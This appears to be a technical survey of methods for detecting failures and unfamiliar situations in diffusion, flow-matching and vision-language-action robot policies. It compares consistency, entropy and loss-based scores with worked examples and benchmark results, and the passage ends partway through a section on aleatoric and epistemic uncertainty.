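# Detecting failure and novelty in diffusion and vision-language-action robot policies

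## How generative robot policies act and what a failure detector must notice

A robot policy is a program that turns sensor readings, such as camera images and joint positions, into motion commands. In much current research on robot arms, the policy is a neural network trained by imitation learning. People demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot through it, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded motions. This can work with little data. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used 15 to 200 demonstrations per task to train policies to push objects, close a box and cover an object with a cloth.

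Demonstrations show only the states that a competent demonstrator passes through. A slightly wrong motion puts the gripper in a position the demonstrations don't cover, which makes the next prediction a little worse, and the errors compound. A change in the surroundings can start the same process. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists changes that still disrupt the most capable policies, including changes in an object's shape or position, the lighting, and the phrasing of the instruction. The network keeps producing well-formed motion commands throughout, so a command's format doesn't show whether the command is good or bad.

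A failure detector is a program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when a rollout is going wrong. A rollout is one attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or the time limit. The signals available to the detector depend on how the policy produces its motions.

### From noise or tokens to an action chunk

Generative policies sample their actions from a learned distribution instead of computing a single answer. The best-known kind is the diffusion policy. In training, random noise ε goes into a demonstrated action sequence a⁰, and the network ε_θ learns to recover that noise by minimising

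‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱᵢ a⁰ + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) ε, s, i)‖²

where s is the robot's observation, i is the noise level, and ᾱᵢ fixes how much of the original motion survives at that level. At run time the process goes backwards. It starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step (100 steps in the policies of Agia and colleagues) until a usable motion remains. Two runs from the same camera image start from different noise and may end in different motions.

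Flow-matching policies also turn noise into motion. The network learns a velocity for every point between noise and action, and following those velocities carries a random starting point to a finished action sequence. According to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), flow matching has brought faster sampling and smoother motion.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is larger and more general. It starts as a vision-language model (VLM), a network that answers questions in text about images or video, and is then trained on robot data to turn images and a written instruction into actions. The action head, the part that outputs the actions, comes in several designs. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for VLAs, sorts them by mechanism. OpenVLA divides the range of each motion command into intervals and outputs the number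 of an interval as a token, much as a language model outputs a word. π0 generates continuous motion by flow matching. Its variant π0-FAST also outputs tokens, but they encode the motion as frequencies.

A token-based VLA outputs a probability with each token, which a failure detector can use to gauge the policy's uncertainty. Diffusion and flow policies don't output these probabilities, so a detector has to draw many samples and compare them to see how consistent they are.

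VLAs remain unreliable on tasks they were not specifically trained for. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) found that the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 30 of 108 trials of such tasks on a real arm, and that the best VLA on the simulated benchmark RoboLab-120 scored 49.2%. A general-purpose AI model commanding the same arm directly succeeded in 104 of the 108 trials, but its reasoning alone took an average of 211 seconds per successful trial.

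All these policies can plan several actions at once, in a sequence called an action chunk. Typically the robot executes only the first part of a chunk before the policy makes a new observation and plans again. For one of their tasks, Agia and colleagues used chunks of 16 actions, of which the robot executed 8. At step 0 the policy plans steps 0 to 15, and the robot executes steps 0 to 7. At step 8 the policy plans steps 8 to 23, so both chunks include steps 8 to 15. In general, planning h actions and executing k of them leaves an overlap of h − k steps. A policy that is steadily pursuing one course of action should plan roughly the same actions for those steps both times, and temporal consistency scores measure whether it does.

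*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) lists current VLAs that by default execute from 7 to 50 actions before planning again. At the 20 actions per second of the paper's simulator, the robot moves for 0.35 to 2.5 seconds between one camera image and the next, and a detector that reads the policy's plans gets nothing new during that time. If the policy executes its whole chunk, successive plans don't overlap, so the detector can't compare them. When π0.5 executed 10 actions instead of 50, its success rate on one set of simulated tasks rose from 85.7% to 98.2%, so a detector tuned at one setting may face rather different behaviour at another.

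### Several good actions at once

A situation often allows several distinct good actions. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, or grasp a cup from the side or from above. Demonstrators do some of each, and a generative policy can learn to sample either. This is called action multimodality. Because of it, the variation within a batch of sampled actions, which is the most obvious alarm signal, is unreliable. The samples can vary widely even when all of them are good.

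Variance can be higher when all of a policy's sampled paths are good than when many are bad. Suppose a robot is approaching an obstacle, and half of the sampled paths pass exactly 10 cm to the left and half exactly 10 cm to the right. Every path is good, but the standard deviation is 10 cm. If the paths were spread evenly across the same 20 cm, many would run straight into the obstacle, yet the standard deviation would be only about 5.8 cm. Römer and colleagues argue for measuring entropy rather than variance. Entropy is low when samples gather in a few tight clusters, however far apart, and high when they are scattered.

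In PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, Agia and colleagues found that variance was a weak failure detector because samples could vary widely in both successes and failures. Multimodality can't be the whole explanation. The policy has far fewer options in their box-closing task, yet variance caught only 28% of the failures on boxes of unfamiliar sizes.

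A trained policy can be less multimodal than its training data suggests. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a test in which clockwise and counterclockwise pushes were equally common in every batch of training data. Each of ten training runs still produced a policy that almost always pushed in one direction, and the direction differed between runs. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) attributes the advantage of generative policies on common benchmarks to computing an action in several supervised steps, with some randomness, rather than to capturing multimodality. A builder who wants to choose a signal because it tolerates multimodality should therefore first sample actions from the actual policy to check whether they are multimodal.

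### Unfamiliar, uncertain and failing

Unfamiliarity, uncertainty and failure are easy to confuse when building a detector. A situation is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), when it is unlike the policy's training data. A policy is uncertain when its sampled actions do not cluster around one or a few clear options. Agia and colleagues define a failed rollout as one in which the robot does not complete the task within the time limit, so a robot that closes the box in time but damages the lids has succeeded.

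Novelty, failure and uncertainty don't guarantee one another. A policy may handle a new object well, or it may put an object in the wrong place with no sign of uncertainty. Römer and colleagues point out that its actions can also be briefly uncertain in a rollout that succeeds, for example because the demonstrators did different things at that moment.

In the box-closing task, the policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with boxes of familiar sizes and in 41% of rollouts with boxes of unfamiliar sizes.

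| Box | Outcome | Share of rollouts with such boxes | A failure detector should | A perfect novelty alarm would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Success | 91% | stay silent | stay silent |
| Familiar | Failure | 9% | raise an alarm | miss it |
| Unfamiliar | Success | 41% | stay silent | raise a false alarm |
| Unfamiliar | Failure | 59% | raise an alarm | raise an alarm |

The case in the third row caused false alarms in one study. Agia and colleagues tested three detectors that compare embeddings, the vectors of numbers a network uses to represent its input internally, with embeddings from earlier successful rollouts. All three raised an alarm in every successful rollout with an unfamiliar box.

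How well unfamiliarity predicts failure depends on the policy. Ide and colleagues tested two VLAs that succeeded on about 98% of a benchmark's standard object placements, this time moving the target object by 4 to 12 cm. They kept only placements where a third VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time, which is good evidence that the task remained feasible. X-VLA succeeded in 22.1% of rollouts and π0.5 in 89.5%. An alarm on every shifted placement would have been correct in about 78% of X-VLA's rollouts but only about 10% of π0.5's.

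Novelty is still informative about failure. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark, all four general-purpose policies tested scored lower overall in unfamiliar conditions than in training-like ones. But VLAs are expected to handle new tasks, and *SAFE* rejects the assumption that every unseen task is a failure. Any detector's results should show whether failures in familiar situations score higher than successes in unfamiliar ones, the comparison Römer and colleagues single out.

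### Erratic failures and progress failures

Agia and colleagues divide failures into two kinds, which give a detector different signs to look for. In an erratic failure, the policy's plans keep changing. The robot may start to pass an obstacle on the left, switch to the right, and hit it. In a progress failure, the policy acts steadily but does not advance the task. The arm may stall, drift away, or drop a cloth before reaching the object it was meant to cover.

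Erratic motion can knock things over within moments, so the detector has to raise an alarm quickly, which it can do by comparing successive plans. A stalled arm is less urgent, but its plans may agree perfectly with one another, in which case the detector has to determine from the scene whether the task is progressing.

The division is useful, but it may not cover every failure, as Agia and colleagues acknowledge. In the real-robot trials of Bagherieh and colleagues, the specialist policies often attempted an impossible grasp until time ran out, which is clearly a progress failure. But π0.5 also tended to grasp the right object, drop it and grasp it again, which is harder to classify. This behaviour looks erratic over half a minute but may look steady from one chunk to the next, so a detector that compares only neighbouring chunks could miss it.

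### From score to response

Most detectors have the same four parts: a score, a way of aggregating it over time, a threshold and a response.

At each step, usually each time the policy plans, the detector computes a score, with higher values meaning that failure is more likely. A single odd moment means little, so the detector then combines scores over time. Agia and colleagues add up all scores since the start, which catches slight but persistent trouble. Römer and colleagues add up only the most recent scores, using a sliding window. A running sum grows even in a healthy rollout. If every step scores 1, the sum reaches 12 after twelve steps, while the sum over a three-step window stays at 3.

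The detector raises an alarm when the aggregate score crosses a threshold. Builders usually set the threshold using calibration rollouts, which are successful runs of the policy in familiar conditions. They use only successes because failures can endanger the robot and no collection would cover every way to fail. Agia and colleagues used 50 successes for each simulated task and 10 for a physical task, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the successes' scores. Conformal prediction uses such a threshold to bound the false-alarm rate, provided that new rollouts resemble the calibration rollouts.

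In *SAFE*, an alarm either aborts the task or hands control to a person. The response determines how early and how reliable the alarm must be, because an abort is useless after a collision and a person will probably stop responding to a detector that raises false alarms.

### Scoring a detector

Evaluators run a detector on finished rollouts and compare its alarms with the outcomes. If the detector raises an alarm at any point, a failed rollout counts as detected and a successful one counts as a false alarm.

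Agia and colleagues tested their detectors on 10 successful and 10 failed rollouts of a physical robot pushing a chair under a table. One detector raised an alarm in 8 of the failures and 1 of the successes, so its detection rate is 0.8 and its false-alarm rate is 0.1. Balanced accuracy averages the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm, which gives (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85, compared with 0.5 for chance. Averaging the two matters when failures are rare. With 95 successes and 5 failures, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Because the chair test had only ten failures, a different result on one of them would change the detection rate by ten percentage points.

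Unlike these figures, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, and 0.5 is again chance. To compute it, we give each of the 20 rollouts one number, such as its highest aggregated score, and compare every failure with every success, which makes 100 pairs. With one fixed threshold, the 8 detected failures all outscore the 9 successes that raised no alarm, which accounts for 72 pairs. If 5 of those 8 failures also outscore the success that set off the false alarm, and each of the 2 missed failures outscores 5 of the other 9 successes, that adds 5 and 10 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.87. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists, but the threshold in use may still be poor.

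Neither balanced accuracy nor AUROC accounts for how early an alarm comes. Römer and colleagues therefore propose timestep-wise accuracy (TWA), which is balanced accuracy with a discount for delay. A failure detected after a fraction d of the time limit counts as 1 − d instead of 1. If the 8 alarms in the example came 40% of the way through, each would count as 0.6, and the TWA would be (8 × 0.6 / 10 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.69. If they had all come at the last step, it would be 0.45. A detector that raises an alarm at the first step of every rollout scores 0.5, the same as one that never raises an alarm.

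The last item, the clock baseline, is a mock detector used for comparison that scores each step by elapsed time alone. Successful robots stop when they finish, whereas failing ones often run until the time limit. Suppose all 10 successes end before 80% of the limit and all 10 failures run for the full time. A clock that raises its alarm at 80% then reaches a balanced accuracy and an AUROC of 1.0, and a TWA of 0.6.

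## Measuring whether successive action plans agree

When successive action chunks overlap, Agia and colleagues treat disagreement between the two plans over the shared steps as a warning sign. They reason that every plan depends on an implicit forecast. For example, choosing good actions for steps 8 to 15 requires predicting what the scene will look like at step 8. If the forecast was right, the plan made at step 8 should continue the earlier one. If it was wrong, for instance because a lid has sprung back, or if the policy has never encountered this kind of situation, the two plans are likely to diverge.

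The score is called STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. A detector named Sentinel combines STAC with a VLM that assesses progress from video.

### From two batches of plans to one score

At each planning step, the policy samples a batch of chunks from the same observation. The robot executes one, and the rest are used only for detection. Agia and colleagues sampled 256 chunks for PushT, where the policy has many options, and 32 for closing the box and covering the object. STAC keeps only the actions for the time steps that the older and newer batches both cover, and it ignores the gripper's open and close commands.

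A statistical distance D then compares the two sets. STAC adds up the distances since the start of the rollout, so that after j replans the score is

η_j = D(P₀, Q₁) + D(P₁, Q₂) + … + D(P_{j−1}, Q_j)

where P_{i−1} and Q_i are the older and newer sets of actions for the steps that planning steps i − 1 and i share.

One choice for D is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which sets the similarity of samples within each batch against their similarity across the two batches:

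D(P, Q) = E[κ(a, a′)] + E[κ(b, b′)] − 2 E[κ(a, b)], with κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β)

Here a and a′ are samples from P, b and b′ are samples from Q, and E is the average over pairs. The similarity κ is 1 for identical plans and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, and β controls how quickly it falls. If both batches contain the same motions in the same proportions, the terms cancel and D is 0.

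The alternative, KL divergence, requires a smooth probability density for each batch and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. It is large when the new plans include motions that were improbable in the old batch, if the average is taken over the new batch, or when the new plans no longer include some of the old motions, if it is taken over the old batch. MMD and KL performed about equally well in PushT.

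The sum of the distances detects slight but persistent jitter. It also detects plans that disagree more often than usual, even when no single disagreement is unusually large. Because the distances are never negative, the sum never decreases, so a rollout's final value is also its highest. This makes it easier to set a threshold from successful runs.

### A choice between left and right

Suppose a robot is approaching an obstacle. For simplicity, let the overlap be a single step with one coordinate, −1 for passing on the left and +1 for passing on the right, and let β be 1. Then κ is 1 for two plans that pass on the same side and e⁻⁴, about 0.018, for two that pass on opposite sides.

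| Older batch | Newer batch | Situation | Gap between one random plan from each | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | Both routes are still open | 0 or 2, equally likely | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | The robot has committed to the left | 0 or 2, equally likely | 0.49 |
| All left | All left | Steady course | 0 | 0 |
| All left | All right | The policy has reversed | 2 | 1.96 |

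The first row shows why comparing single plans is misleading. The policy's distribution of plans hasn't changed, but half of the time the gap is 2, the same as in a complete reversal. MMD distinguishes the two cases.

In the second row, the robot has executed the start of a plan that goes left, which closes off the other route, so every new plan goes left. STAC's score rises by a quarter of what a full reversal would add, even though nothing is wrong. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) suspect in *VLA-FAIL* that decisions like this cause false alarms, because STAC compares the new plans with motions the robot never carried out.

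Successful rollouts contain such decisions too, so a threshold calibrated on them makes some allowance for commitments. If a commitment adds 0.49 to the total in a typical success and ordinary noise adds 0.4, a threshold of about 1 avoids a false alarm and still detects a reversal. But if some successes involve three commitments and others none, the threshold has to cover the highest totals, and failures then take longer to cross it. A new scene that offers more choices than any calibration rollout could still cause a false alarm.

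MMD can also stay near 0, as in the first row, when the robot fails. If a policy stays evenly split between left and right until the robot hits the obstacle, the plans the robot follows may alternate between the two sides, but the two batches look alike every time. Comparing each new plan with the one the robot was just following would reveal the alternation.

### STAC in simulation

PushT is the more demanding test, because the policy can push the block into place in many ways. In the main comparison on PushT, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. The other methods included the variance of the sampled actions and the similarity of embeddings to those from successful rollouts. With the standard setting of 8 executed actions per chunk, STAC detected 95% of failures and raised alarms in fewer than 5% of successes. PushT involves many harmless decisions, but they evidently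 didn't stop the score from separating failures from successes, which is decent support for the reply about calibration.

In PushT, Agia and colleagues also tried a simpler consistency score, which measures the distance from the plan the robot was following to the closest plan in the new batch. It did worse than the competing methods that ignore consistency, mainly because it raised more false alarms.

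Replanning more often weakened STAC. In PushT, its detection rate fell from 95% when the policy executed 8 actions before replanning to 78% with 4 and 61% with 2. The scene changes so little within two steps that successive batches look similar even when the policy is failing. This is a drawback because frequent replanning can make a policy more successful.

In the box-closing task, STAC with MMD reached an accuracy of 0.96 on a test set whose failures were mostly erratic. It raised an alarm in 99% of the failures and 6% of the successes. It also raised no alarm in 93% of the successes with unfamiliar boxes, whereas the embedding detectors raised false alarms in all of them. In failures with unfamiliar boxes, its alarms weren't especially early, coming an average of 14.7 seconds into rollouts limited to 24 seconds.

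However, this task doesn't show that consistency is the best signal. Another score reached 0.94 without comparing successive plans. It measures how well the network recovers noise added to the policy's own sampled actions, which is the same objective the network was trained on. Agia and colleagues suggest that such alternatives do well here because the policy has fewer options than in PushT.

STAC is weak at detecting progress failures, catching only 44% of them. That figure combines 65% in a version of the box-closing task with mostly progress failures and 12% in the cloth task. In the cloth task, the policy tends to let go of the cloth before reaching the object, and its successive plans agree while it does so.

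### Comparing one plan with the next

Agia and colleagues describe the computation STAC requires as negligible, which is reasonable for a small diffusion policy that samples its batch in parallel on a GPU. VLAs are much larger, and Seligmann and colleagues found that even with 32 samples STAC could not keep up with X-VLA or π0.5 in real time, so they had to evaluate it on recorded rollouts. The delay from a slow detector can also change how the robot behaves and push it into unfamiliar states.

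Their alternative, action chunk consistency (ACC), needs no extra samples. It compares the unexecuted remainder of the last plan with the beginning of the new one:

ŝ_t = average over overlapping steps i and coordinates d of |old_{i,d} − new_{i,d}| / v_d

The coordinates are the three that give the position of the end of the arm. The divisor v_d is the distance between the lowest and highest positions in the new plan along coordinate d, and is used as a measure of speed. A disagreement of 1 cm therefore counts as 0.05 when the arm sweeps across 20 cm and as 0.5 when it makes a 2 cm insertion. A minimum value for v_d keeps the score from becoming extremely large when the robot is almost still.

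The score then goes through heavy smoothing:

s_t = 0.9 s_{t−1} + 0.1 ŝ_t

A single change of plan adds only a tenth of its size to the score, and its effect then fades. If the disagreement persists, the score keeps rising but takes seven planning steps to reach half its final value. Seligmann and colleagues found that strong smoothing was necessary for good detection rates, but they also show failures in which it delayed the alarm.

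They compared ACC with STAC on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that perturbs standard manipulation tasks. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that fall in failed rollouts and recall is the detection rate. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one scores about the policy's failure rate, so scores for different policies aren't directly comparable. STAC scored 1.00 and ACC 0.96 with X-VLA, while STAC scored 0.45 and ACC 0.75 with π0.5. ACC also did better with both policies on a measure that gives higher scores for earlier detection. The π0.5 result may understate STAC's performance, because 32 samples is an eighth of what Agia and colleagues used where the policy had many options.

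Dividing by speed raised ACC's score considerably for X-VLA, from 0.75 to 0.96 on the benchmark's suite of long tasks. The effect was smaller and less consistent for π0.5, and on one suite the score fell from 0.68 to 0.65.

### ActProbe and the labels it needs

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single plan per step, but it trains a small network on two features. The first is the temporal consistency error, which is the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of two successive chunks. The second is the action chunk magnitude, which is the square root of the sum of squared entries in the current chunk. *ActProbe* includes magnitude because successful robots tend to make small, smooth movements, whereas oversized corrections often precede a failure.

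The network has about 24,000 parameters and is recurrent, so it can respond to both sudden jumps and slow drift. It starts from an encoding of the task description. Training requires complete rollouts, both successful and failed. Every step is labeled with the rollout's final outcome, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. A team with only successful runs can't train the network, but it can use STAC or ACC. ActProbe also takes elapsed time as an input, which may account for some of its accuracy.

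Huang and colleagues tested ActProbe on simulated household and tabletop tasks with four VLAs, training it on 50 rollouts per task. Using only the first quarter of each rollout, it reached an average AUROC of 0.76. They also tested an untrained score that compares overlapping single plans. On the seven of nine test sets where successive chunks overlapped, this score averaged 0.69 and ActProbe averaged 0.76, so most of the early signal was available without failure labels.

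Extra samples didn't help in their tests. With π0.5 on household tasks, a small network given the disagreement among resampled chunks scored 0.68 on tasks absent from its training data. The same kind of network scored 0.71 when given the overlap between successive plans. MMD on resampled chunks, without training, scored 0.52, barely better than chance.

These results are hard to reconcile with those on PushT, where comparing whole batches clearly beat comparing the plan in progress with its nearest match. The scores differ in detail, and ACC's smoothing removes isolated disagreements that the PushT version would have counted. The policies may differ too. A VLA fine-tuned on a limited set of tasks may produce only one way of doing each, in which case a single plan represents the whole batch well. If this guess is right, STAC's extra samples are worth the added computation only when the policy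 produces several distinct plans for the same situation.

### Direction reversals and jerk

Policies such as OpenVLA output one action at a time, so successive plans have no overlap to compare. For these policies, ActProbe instead uses the difference between consecutive actions, which measures how smoothly the robot moves. A detector can compute such measures from the commands alone, without training or access to the policy.

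In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) tested several of these measures on three policies in simulation. Despite the title, none of the three is built on a vision-language model. VQ-BeT, which generates motion from discrete tokens, and a diffusion policy both performed PushT. ACT, which outputs continuous action chunks, passed a cube between two arms. The table gives each measure's AUROC for predicting failure.

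| Measure | VQ-BeT | Diffusion policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps at which a joint command reverses direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Number of speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Share of steps spent stalled | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Direction reversals were informative for all three policies. They are a rough proxy for plan disagreement, since a policy that keeps changing its plan will often send the arm back the way it came. Jerk was useful mainly for VQ-BeT. Gupta explains that jumps between tokens produce abrupt motion, whereas denoising keeps a diffusion policy's motion smooth even when the robot is failing. Speed violations were nearly useless for the diffusion policy and ACT, although speed limits are a common safety check. With the diffusion policy, successful rollouts had slightly more violations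 than failed ones because they involved larger and more decisive movements.

The contrast between VQ-BeT and the diffusion policy is fairly convincing because both performed the same task under the same conditions. ACT's place between them is less convincing because ACT performed a different task, and its AUROC for jerk comes from 50 rollouts, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.84. Gupta didn't test π0 or OpenVLA, so the advice to watch jerk in policies that output tokens is an extrapolation for VLAs.

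Another limitation is that Gupta computed each measure over the whole episode, after it had ended, so we can't tell from these figures how well the measures would work as a live alarm. A robot that gets stuck and then wobbles until time runs out will have a high reversal rate by the end, but perhaps not when a warning would have helped.

### Computing cost and blind spots

| Score | Extra samples from the policy | Added computing time | Needs failed rollouts |
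|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | A batch of 32 to 256 chunks | Small for diffusion policies, too long for real-time use with the VLAs tested | No |
| ACC | None | 1 to 3 ms, including VLA-FAIL's second score, which reads embeddings | No |
| ActProbe | None | About 3 ms | Yes |
| Reversals and jerk | None | About 0.013 ms | No |

For scale, X-VLA takes 136 ms to produce a chunk and π0.5 takes 77 ms on the hardware that Seligmann and colleagues used, so computing time is hardly a reason to prefer one score over another among those that need no extra samples. The access they require may matter, because although all of them work with a policy whose internals are hidden, ACC needs the complete chunk, including the part the robot never executes.

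These scores all tend to miss failures in which the robot moves well but does the wrong thing. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a policy that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction. ACC was also weaker than their embedding score when a policy retried the same action endlessly. ActProbe might learn to recognise a stalled arm from small commands late in a rollout, but a smooth grasp of the wrong cup gives it little evidence of failure. Identifying that failure requires information about the scene and the instruction, and none of these scores takes the scene as input.

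## Measuring how uncertain the policy is at a single moment

Consistency scores don't work at the first planning step or when a policy executes whole chunks. Uncertainty scores avoid this problem because they use only a single planning step. However, it is hard to tell whether a policy is uncertain because it has several good actions to choose from or because it has none.

### Action-chunk entropy

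Römer and colleagues sample a batch of B chunks from the same observation and compute their action-chunk entropy (ACE). For each future time step in the chunk, the detector takes the B predicted positions of the end of the arm, divides the space they span into cells, and counts the positions in each cell. With n_c positions in cell c, the score is

ACE = Ê₀ + Ê₁ + … + Ê_{H−1}, where Ê_i = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c and p_c = n_c / B

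Here H is the number of steps in the chunk and Ê_i is the entropy at step i, in bits. Each cell's width is a fixed fraction of the range of motion in the calibration rollouts, so a batch that spans less than one cell has zero entropy. Each step has its own histogram because a histogram over whole chunks would have too many cells for any practical batch to fill.

Suppose that at one step the positions vary along a single line, which the detector divides into eight bins numbered 1 to 8.

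| Samples | Entropy | Variance of the bin number |
|---|---|---|
| All in one bin | 0 bits | 0 |
| Half in bin 1, half in bin 8 | 1 bit | 12.25 |
| Spread evenly over all eight bins | 3 bits | 5.25 |

The second row shows a policy choosing between two distinct routes, and the third shows a policy with no clear plan. Only entropy ranks the third as more uncertain. But entropy also rises with the number of good options, so ACE works better with a few good options than with many. Eight tight clusters, one per bin, would score 3 bits even if all eight routes were good.

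Römer and colleagues compared ACE with STAC on three simulated tasks that allow several good actions.

| Task | STAC: detection / false-alarm rate | ACE: detection / false-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy, STAC / ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 9% / 14% | 76% / 46% | 0.48 / 0.65 |
| Stacking blocks | 35% / 4% | 84% / 39% | 0.66 / 0.73 |
| PushT | 49% / 7% | 99% / 57% | 0.71 / 0.71 |

ACE detected far more failures but also raised far more false alarms. Part of the difference comes from the thresholds. Each method used the threshold type that gave it the best average TWA, and ACE's was more sensitive. Balanced accuracy is the fairer comparison, and ACE scores higher on it in two of the three tasks. STAC's 49% on PushT is much lower than the 95% that Agia and colleagues reported. Here STAC used a sliding window instead of its usual running sum. Römer and colleagues argue that the running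 sum detects failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer.

ACE can also miss failures when the demonstrations vary a lot, because the policy's samples then vary even in successful calibration rollouts, which raises the threshold. Römer and colleagues' full detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if ACE exceeds its threshold and the scene looks unfamiliar.

### Re-noising the chosen action

*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) scores only the chunk that the robot is about to execute. It adds fresh noise to the chunk and measures how well the diffusion policy's network removes it. The score is the policy's training loss, computed on the policy's own action instead of a demonstrator's and averaged over 512 random combinations of noise and noise level.

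To set the threshold, the detector computes the same loss for every training example and takes a high quantile, the 99th percentile in most tasks. If the loss exceeds the threshold at K planning steps in a row (K was 1 or 2), the robot requests help. Requiring consecutive violations filters out brief fluctuations. An expert completes the task from there, and the new demonstration is added to the training data.

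Multimodality doesn't necessarily raise the loss, because the loss is calculated only for the action the policy chose. A clockwise push can have a low loss even if an anticlockwise push was equally likely. The usual alternative is to train several policies and measure the variance of their actions, but this variance can be high whenever a task has several solutions.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a simulated pushing task, with demonstrations from either one expert or two experts who preferred opposite rotations.

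| Demonstrations | Diffusion loss: detection / false-alarm rate | Five-policy variance: detection / false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 83% / 8% | 100% / 89% |
| Two experts | 100% / 48% | 29% / 10% |

With demonstrations from two experts, the five-policy detector missed most failures. Lee and colleagues suggest that the diverging demonstrations made it insensitive to unfamiliar situations. The diffusion loss did better, but its false-alarm rate rose sixfold. The increase may be due to the second expert or to the threshold, which was the 90th percentile in this condition instead of the 99th.

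### Token probabilities and short spikes

At each step, OpenVLA outputs seven tokens, six for the movement of the hand and one for the gripper. Each token selects one of 256 intervals, and the probabilities come with the action at no extra cost. The simplest score is the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability. Entropy uses all 256 probabilities:

H_{t,d} = −Σ_v p_{t,d}(v) log p_{t,d}(v)

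where t is the time step, d is the motion coordinate and v runs over the intervals. Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.5. If a single other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, and if all 255 others share it equally, the entropy is about 5 bits. The first score can't distinguish these cases. Entropy, however, ignores the distance between intervals, so hesitation between two nearly identical motions counts as much as hesitation between opposite ones.

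A common way to score a rollout is to average the entropy over all steps and coordinates. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, call this the averaging trap. Suppose a failed rollout has an entropy of 1 for 450 steps and 3 for the 50 steps in which the robot fumbles a grasp. Its average is 1.2, lower than that of a successful rollout with a steady entropy of 1.3. Their remedy is to average over a sliding window and keep the highest window average:

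S = max over t of (e_t + e_{t+1} + … + e_{t+w−1}) / w

where e_t is the mean entropy of the seven tokens at step t. With w = 50, the failed rollout scores 3 and the successful one still scores 1.3. The window can't be too short, because successful rollouts contain brief harmless spikes. Taking the single highest value did worse than averaging the whole rollout, and windows of 50 to 90 steps, roughly 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, worked best.

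Tang and colleagues added two refinements. One gives more weight to entropy when a motion command has just reversed direction. The other jointly tunes the window, the reversal weight and a separate weight for each motion coordinate. The table shows AUROC on four sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation.

| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 (long tasks) |
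|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the rollout | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Highest window | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Highest window, weighted by reversals | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| All weights tuned | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement comes from the window. The evidence for weighting reversals is weaker, because on Object and Goal the automatic tuning gave nearly all the weight to moments without a reversal. The tuning also needs labelled failures, although settings tuned on Spatial alone reached 0.715 to 0.819 on the other three sets. The results also call for caution because a maximum has more chances to be high in a longer rollout, and failed rollouts tend to be longer. In *SAFE*'s comparison, simpler token scores on OpenVLA were close to chance.

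### The path from noise to action

For flow-based VLAs, which have no token probabilities, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, show that the shape of the path from noise to action contains information about uncertainty. If s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished action), an ideally trained network's velocity at point x is

v(x, s) = (m(x, s) − x) / (1 − s)

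where m(x, s) is the average of the finished actions that x could still lead to. If only one action is possible, m never changes, and the path is a straight line at constant speed. If several are possible, m shifts as the path commits to one of them, and the velocity changes. The score, denoising acceleration, adds up these changes over p denoising steps and divides by the average speed:

accel = p · (‖v₁ − v₀‖ + … + ‖v_{p−1} − v_{p−2}‖) / (‖v₀‖ + … + ‖v_{p−1}‖)

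In one dimension, four steps with velocities 1, 1, 1, 1 give a score of 0, and velocities 1, 1, 3, 3 give a score of 4 × 2 / 8 = 1. The policy already computes these velocities, so the score needs no extra model calls.

Rao and colleagues compared the score with the spread of resampled chunks in 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The rank correlation was positive in all 12, ranging from 0.38 to 0.83 when the score used the whole path. They also tested failure detection with four VLAs on two simulated benchmarks, setting thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate. The average detection rate across these eight settings was 66% for denoising acceleration, 60% for STAC, 55% for ACE and 52% for a flow-matching version of the Diff-DAgger loss.

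The lead over STAC comes from one setting, in which the policy executed whole chunks. Without that setting, both methods average 68%. Matching STAC is still a good result, because this score needs no extra samples, while STAC used 32.

### Varied demonstrations and missing data

A policy's actions can be uncertain because the demonstrators did different things in the same situation, or because the demonstrations hardly cover the situation. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More demonstrations reduce only epistemic uncertainty, which is the more worrying kind in an unfamiliar scene.

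The two can be separated by considering several models that fit the training data about equally well. Writing θ for a model's weights, the variance of an action a given an observation o splits into two parts:

Var(a | o) = E_θ[Var(a | o, θ)] + Var_θ(E[a | o, θ])

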